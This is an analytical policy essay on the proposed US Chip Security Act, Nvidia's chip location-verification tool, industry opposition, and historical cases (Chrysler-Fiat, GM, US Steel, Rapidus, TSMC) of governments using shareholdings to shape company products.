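The act moved closer to passing this week. On December 3, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that this was the first time he had signalled support for them. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and Congress was expected to release the text within days, according to Faisal. Both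 chambers would still have to pass the defence bill, and the president to sign it. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so this one looks likely to pass, although negotiators can still change the wording.

Members of both parties have supported the act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote in March, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China (Bloomberg's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)). Senator Warren, who supports all three bills, wants every exported chip tagged so officials can tell which country it goes to.

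The act might still not produce a location check, since the Commerce Department could choose audits or accept a company's word instead. An early draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have let American companies certify that they could account for all their chips, if the department was satisfied that they kept secure and continuous control of them. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia might have qualified without any change to its chips. Certification may be enough for such a company, but the chips most likely to be diverted belong to buyers whose assurances are much less reliable.

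Usage limits are even less certain. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill, points out that the bill may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". But the bill would also have officials study whether chips need further mechanisms, which could check a chip's workload or reduce its performance, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. The two provisions are compatible because a study requires nothing of Nvidia, but they help explain why critics see the location check as a first step.

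Foster has confirmed that he plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The bill would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip, and the licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect. This is a usage limit, and Nvidia would have much better grounds for calling it a kill switch.

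### What Nvidia, AMD and their trade association want

Nvidia objected to backdoors and kill switches in August 2025, days after the Chinese regulator summoned it. It had to reassure Chinese customers that its chips were not spying on them while members of Congress were proposing to track those chips. "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", it said in the statement quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Its security chief, David Reber, argued that controls built permanently into hardware are always a bad idea (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*).

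Reber objected to hidden hardware controls but accepted optional software that the user controls, such as the feature that finds a lost phone. The original, voluntary version of Fleet Intelligence was acceptable by that standard. The rule that Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026, is harder to fit into his argument. The tool is neither secret nor a kill switch, but it is no longer optional for neoclouds outside the United States, and its records will go into audits by the Commerce Department.

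*Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) says Bloomberg's reporters called the new policy a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia also said it trusted Congress to decide which chips it may sell to countries of concern, and how many. Two months earlier, Politico had reported that Nvidia and AMD were asking the White House to get chip provisions in the defence bill removed or softened, including changes to the Chip Security Act. At the hearing, Senator Banks reminded Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his earlier export bill.

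The timing suggests that Nvidia was responding to political pressure on the company itself. It announced the policy the day before House members questioned Huang behind closed doors, when the defence bill was almost finished and Nvidia was under investigation over chips that had reached China. No subsidy was involved, and there is no sign that TSMC's grant or the government's Intel shares influenced the decision.

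In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said that the government sets policy and Nvidia must comply fully, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling." He also told senators that not every customer or country would accept Fleet Intelligence (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). That is a fair warning about lost sales, but it is also a reason to prefer an industry-wide rule. If only Nvidia required tracking, a reluctant buyer could go to AMD, whereas the Chip Security Act would require AMD to meet the same requirement.

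The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents both companies, opposes such a rule. Its president, John Neuffer, said its members were committed to obeying export controls but could not support "blanket mandates" for unproven mechanisms on chips (DQIndia, *Semiconductor Industry Association statement on Chip Security Act*). The association also argues that rushing to require these features could damage trust in American chips (NBC News, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, June 2026). *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, a commentary in the Indian trade magazine DQIndia, accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify where chips are, but objects to a government mandate because foreign buyers might conclude that Washington controlled the chips.

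The argument about trust deserves more weight than the one about feasibility, which Nvidia's own tool has largely answered. A buyer in Europe or the Gulf may reasonably wonder who receives the location data. But the restrictions on China already give such buyers reason to worry about American control, and a secure location check might persuade officials to approve more sales. Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China* reports that six companies that specialise in tracking sensitive shipments made a similar case to congressional leaders in June. Some of those companies could benefit by selling the tracking services.

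The association is also asking Congress to extend the manufacturing tax credit and create a new one for design. Congress could offer both credits on the condition that the association's members drop their opposition to tracking. That would be a more promising use of subsidies than a clause in TSMC's contract, because the association represents the designers as well as the factory owners.

AMD has said much less in public. It does not seem to have published its own position on location verification, although it belongs to the association and has lobbied over the defence bill alongside Nvidia. According to Mills, both companies argue that broad restrictions would speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. That argument concerns how many chips America should sell to China, so AMD could hold it and still accept a location check on the chips it sells elsewhere.

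## Does owning shares make a government more likely to demand governance features?

Owning shares probably doesn't make a government much more likely to demand governance features. The US government required a particular kind of car when it rescued Chrysler in 2009, but it negotiated that term while the company still needed its money. As shareholders, governments have mostly used their influence to protect jobs, factories and their own investments. The United States, Japan and Taiwan all own shares in chipmakers, and none is known to have used them to change what a chip does.

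### Why a shareholder might ask, and why it might not

A large shareholder can usually get a meeting with the chief executive, and may hear about a product early enough to suggest changes. Unlike a private investor, a government also has a reason to put security ahead of profit. If a location check reduced Intel's value by $200 million, the government, with its full 8.6% stake, would bear about $17 million of the loss. It might consider that well worth it if the check made smuggling harder.

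But the government also makes money when Intel's shares rise. At the early December price, a 10% fall would cost it $2.6 billion on paper. That is small compared with the federal budget, but the president has boasted about the profit on these shares and would not want to explain a loss.

The direct cost of a location check is too small to give a shareholder much reason to oppose it. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* estimates that a firmware update would cost a company like Nvidia under $1 million, and that a worldwide network of landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A shareholder would worry more about losing customers who did not want the feature.

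Officials might also favour the company they partly own. The D&O Diary points out that the federal government can now be Intel's regulator, grant provider, defence customer and shareholder at once. If the Chip Security Act passes, the Commerce Department will write the rules for AI chips while owning shares in Intel but not in Nvidia or AMD. It could set the performance threshold so that the rules cover Nvidia's AI chips but not Intel's Xeon processors. Smugglers mostly want AI chips, so there would be a legitimate reason for this threshold, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the shares had influenced the decision.

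The Intel stake could therefore make officials more willing to burden Nvidia. It probably makes them less willing to put conditions on Intel's foundry, because a condition that led chip designers to stay with TSMC would undo officials' efforts to find customers for the foundry.

Research on government ownership gives some support to both sides. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private facilities, such as power plants and water utilities, under American clean air and drinking water laws. The public ones broke the rules more often and were less likely to be penalized. By contrast, Po-Hsuan Hsu, Hao Liang and Pedro Matos found that state-owned companies listed on stock markets did more about environmental issues than other listed companies. Neither result is strong evidence about a stake of under 10% with a restricted vote,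 because the public facilities in the American study were entirely government-owned, and a state that controls a company can choose its managers.

### How Fiat earned shares with a fuel-efficient car

The Chrysler rescue is the best example of a government linking ownership of a company to the design of its products. Chrysler filed for bankruptcy in April 2009. Under an operating agreement signed that June, the Italian carmaker Fiat received 20% of the new Chrysler in return for its technology and management. Fiat could earn three more stakes of 5% each by meeting milestones agreed with the US government.

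| Date | Milestone | Fiat's stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| January 2011 | Commit to making a Fiat engine in Dundee, Michigan | 25% |
| April 2011 | Earn over $1.5 billion from sales outside North America and sign distribution agreements in Brazil and Europe | 30% |
| January 2012 | Commit to building a 40-mile-per-gallon car in the United States | 58.5% |

Fiat bought the other 23.5% between the second and third milestones, according to a company statement reprinted in Autoblog's *Fiat increases Chrysler stake to 58.5%* (2012).

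For the third milestone, a pre-production Dodge Dart, a small saloon, reached 40 miles per gallon in Environmental Protection Agency testing in late December 2011, according to an Associated Press report carried by Michigan Public (2012). Chrysler then wrote to the Treasury that it was irrevocably committed to assembling the car in Belvidere, Illinois, and Fiat's stake rose automatically. Fiat had paid the Treasury $500 million for 6% of Chrysler in July 2011. At that price, the increase in its stake was worth about $420 million.

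The Treasury had sold its last Chrysler shares in that July deal, five months before the test. Meeting the milestone still increased Fiat's stake because the terms were in the operating agreement. By then the only other owner was a health care trust for retired car workers, so the increase reduced the trust's stake.

The result was modest. The 40 miles per gallon was an unadjusted laboratory figure, and the window sticker on the most efficient Dart showed a combined rating of about 32. Chrysler stopped making the car in 2016. Fiat might also have built something similar without the reward, because it specialized in small cars and federal fuel economy rules were getting stricter.

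The Commerce Department could offer Intel a similar deal by returning some of its shares in exchange for a certified location check. Five million shares would be worth about $300 million at the December price. But Fiat needed only one successful test and a promise to start production. For a location check, it would make more sense to return the shares in stages as Intel sold chips with the feature, and to stop if researchers broke the check and Intel did not fix it. The government also had an official fuel economy test ready in 2009, whereas NIST would first have to write a test for location checks.

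### The hands-off policy at General Motors

The Treasury had much more power at General Motors. It received 60.8% of the new company in 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors*, and could appoint most of the first directors. It could have told GM what cars to build, but chose not to.

The U.S. Treasury's *FACT SHEET* (2009) explained that the government could set conditions before investing, but would then manage its shares "in a hands-off, commercial manner". It would put no government employees on the board and vote only on central matters such as the choice of directors. Ron Bloom, a senior Treasury adviser, told Congress that President Barack Obama thought it "politically improper and economically unwise" to use the rescues for broader policy aims (Bloom (2009), in *Ramifications of Auto Industry Bankruptcies,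 Part II*). Bloom warned that interfering in daily business would make the companies less likely to survive and repay taxpayers.

This seems slightly inconsistent with the 40-mile-per-gallon car, which the government had agreed on six weeks earlier. GM's rescue plan also included a commitment to build a new small car in an idle American factory. But both fit the rule about conditions set in advance, and the aim at GM was mainly to keep more production in the United States.

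The Treasury was more involved in decisions about its own investment. The Truth About Cars' *The Invisible Hand Of The United States Treasury* (2010) cites a Reuters investigation that found Treasury officials made important decisions about GM's return to the stock market, including its timing, size and bankers' fees.

Regulators don't seem to have gone easy on GM while the government owned it. They finalised tougher fuel economy standards for the whole industry in April 2010, when the Treasury still held most of the company. The same year, the road safety agency decided not to open a formal investigation into GM cars whose airbags had failed to inflate because of a faulty ignition switch, a defect that GM's compensation fund later linked to 124 deaths. But the agency had made the same decision in 2007, before the government owned any of GM, so the shares are unlikely to explain the 2010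 decision.

The fuel economy standards changed cars far more than the Dart milestone did. They applied to Ford and Toyota as well as GM, and the government could impose them without owning shares.

### Stronger rights in US Steel, Rapidus and TSMC

A golden share gives a government a veto over specified company decisions, however much of the company it owns. The United States has one in US Steel, and Japan has one in Rapidus, a start-up that plans to make advanced chips for other companies. Taiwan holds ordinary shares in TSMC through its National Development Fund.

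| | US Steel | Rapidus | TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's holding | One share with no economic value | Largest shareholder, normally with 11.5% of votes | About 6.4% of the shares |
| What it can veto | Closing plants, moving jobs abroad, cutting planned investment | Mergers, new shares and major deals over core technology, under the recommended terms | Nothing by itself |
| What else it gets | One director | More votes if the company is in trouble | A representative on the board |
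| Best-known use | Stopped a plant from shutting down in 2025 | None known | None known |
| Any right over product design | No | No | No |

President Trump obtained the US Steel share in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. Three months later the administration used the share's veto power to stop US Steel from closing its plant in Granite City, Illinois, which employed about 800 people (Paoli 2025). The Intel stake is worth far more but carries no such veto.

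S&P Global (2025) lists detailed terms for US Steel. The company may not close Granite City before June 2027, or its other plants before June 2035, with exceptions such as temporary shutdowns. It needs consent to make major changes to where it gets its raw materials, and its average price on immediate sales may not fall below 85% of a six-month market average. But the published terms don't specify what kinds of steel the company must make.

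In November 2025 Trump appointed David Shapiro as a director under the golden share (Trump (2025), in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*). Shapiro was the Commerce Department lawyer who had pressed Intel to accept its share deal.

An article in the Harvard Law Review, *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, argues that golden shares are useful because a veto makes a company put the national interest before its own. The Granite City case supports this, at least for plant closures. The U.S. Steel golden share also avoids one of the conflicts of interest at Intel, because a government with no economic interest in a company loses no money when the share price falls.

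A veto normally lets a government stop something, but careful wording could turn it into a requirement. The terms of a golden share in a chip designer might require the government's consent for the sale of any AI chip that exceeds a performance threshold and lacks a certified location check. The designer would then have to include the check or ask permission for each exception.

The government would have a hard time getting such a share in Nvidia or AMD, because its power over US Steel came from a law on foreign takeovers that threaten national security, and no foreign company is buying either chip designer. Intel could agree to issue one, but would want something in return.

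Japan has been more cautious with Rapidus. In November 2025 the Industrial Structure Council, which advises the industry ministry, recommended limiting the state's share of votes in normal times to one percentage point more than the largest private shareholder's. The council wanted managers to be able to decide quickly and wanted to limit the harm that political and diplomatic concerns could do to Rapidus's efforts to find customers and raise money. The recommendation is useful evidence about foreign distrust because it comes from a government that wants its own chip company to succeed.

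Japan's government invested 100 billion yen in Rapidus in February 2026, alongside 167.6 billion yen from 32 companies (Jiji Press' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds*). The government received 11.5% of the votes, a share that could rise to 40% if the company's management deteriorated. A further investment in June raised that limit to 60%, according to The Nation, a Thai newspaper.

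The council's recommended terms list 13 kinds of decision that the golden share should cover, two of which concern technology. The state could block a sale of assets related to core technology, or a contract with another company about that technology, if the deal would significantly affect the business. This veto could stop Rapidus from licensing its manufacturing process to a foreign rival, but it would not let the state order a new feature.

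The council also told the government to monitor transistor performance, the share of chips that work, and progress on the design kit, which is the set of files and specifications customers use to design chips for Rapidus's factory. The design kit would be a sensible place to add a secure circuit for storing keys, but Japan's stated reason for monitoring it is to check whether Rapidus can make chips that people will buy.

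Taiwan has had longer than any other government to try influencing a chipmaker as a shareholder. Its development fund put up nearly half of TSMC's starting capital in 1987 and still has a representative on the board. But Taiwan uses the law to control where TSMC's technology goes. It restricts which generations of technology the company may use in factories abroad, and in June 2025 it added Huawei to its export control list. Even a much larger shareholding would not let Taiwan decide what TSMC's customers put in their designs.

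### The cost abroad

Intel earned 76% of its 2024 revenue, about $40 billion, outside the United States. When it announced the share deal, Intel warned investors that having the US government as a major shareholder could bring new restrictions in other countries, for example under foreign subsidy laws. The European Union has had such a law since 2023, which lets it examine large takeovers and public contract bids by companies that have received money from non-EU governments, and block them if the money gives an unfair advantage.

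Companies include warnings like this partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the filing does not show that Intel has lost any sales. Some of the distrust also predates the government's stake. In October 2024, a Chinese cybersecurity association alleged that Intel's processors had security flaws and backdoors, and called for an official review.

Nvidia's experience suggests that governance features can cause trouble for a chipmaker even when no government owns shares in it. According to CSIS, China's internet regulator summoned the company in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, citing claims by American experts that such chips could track users' locations or be switched off remotely. The US government had agreed only weeks earlier to let Nvidia sell the chip in China again.

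China may have had other motives. It wants its companies to buy Chinese AI chips, and a security scare about the H20 helps with that.

Objections from friendlier countries matter more, because those countries have less reason to invent them. CSIS mentions that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter jet, partly because they worry that the United States could control it through its software. CSIS expects some buyers of AI chips to look for more neutral suppliers if American chips come with tracking. That could happen eventually, but customers who want the fastest AI chips do not yet have many other suppliers.

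Government ownership could make these worries worse. A foreign customer might accept a published export rule but still wonder what officials could ask of a company the government partly owns. Intel's customers now know how hard officials pressed the company to accept the share deal, and might reasonably ask whether it could refuse a private request to change its firmware.

The best reply is to make the feature public and let customers check it. Intel could publish the location check's code, the messages it sends and a list of who receives the results. A bank in Frankfurt could have its own experts read the code, then use remote attestation to confirm that its chips were running it. It could record the messages leaving its data centre to confirm that they contained only replies to location pings, and refuse each firmware update until its experts had read it. Publishing the code should not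 help smugglers much, as long as the chip's key stays secret.

CSIS also proposes that NIST lead an independent review of these features with industry and allied governments before Congress requires them, and suggests easier access to American chips for buyers who volunteer for verification. But NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which owns the Intel shares. A foreign buyer might doubt NIST's findings on an Intel chip, especially if a failed test could cost the department money. Laboratories in Germany or Japan could repeat the tests and publish their own results.

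Even a very open process would leave some doubt, because experts can't find a hidden circuit by reading firmware. Openness would help most with customers who are willing to buy American chips but want to know exactly what the location check does.
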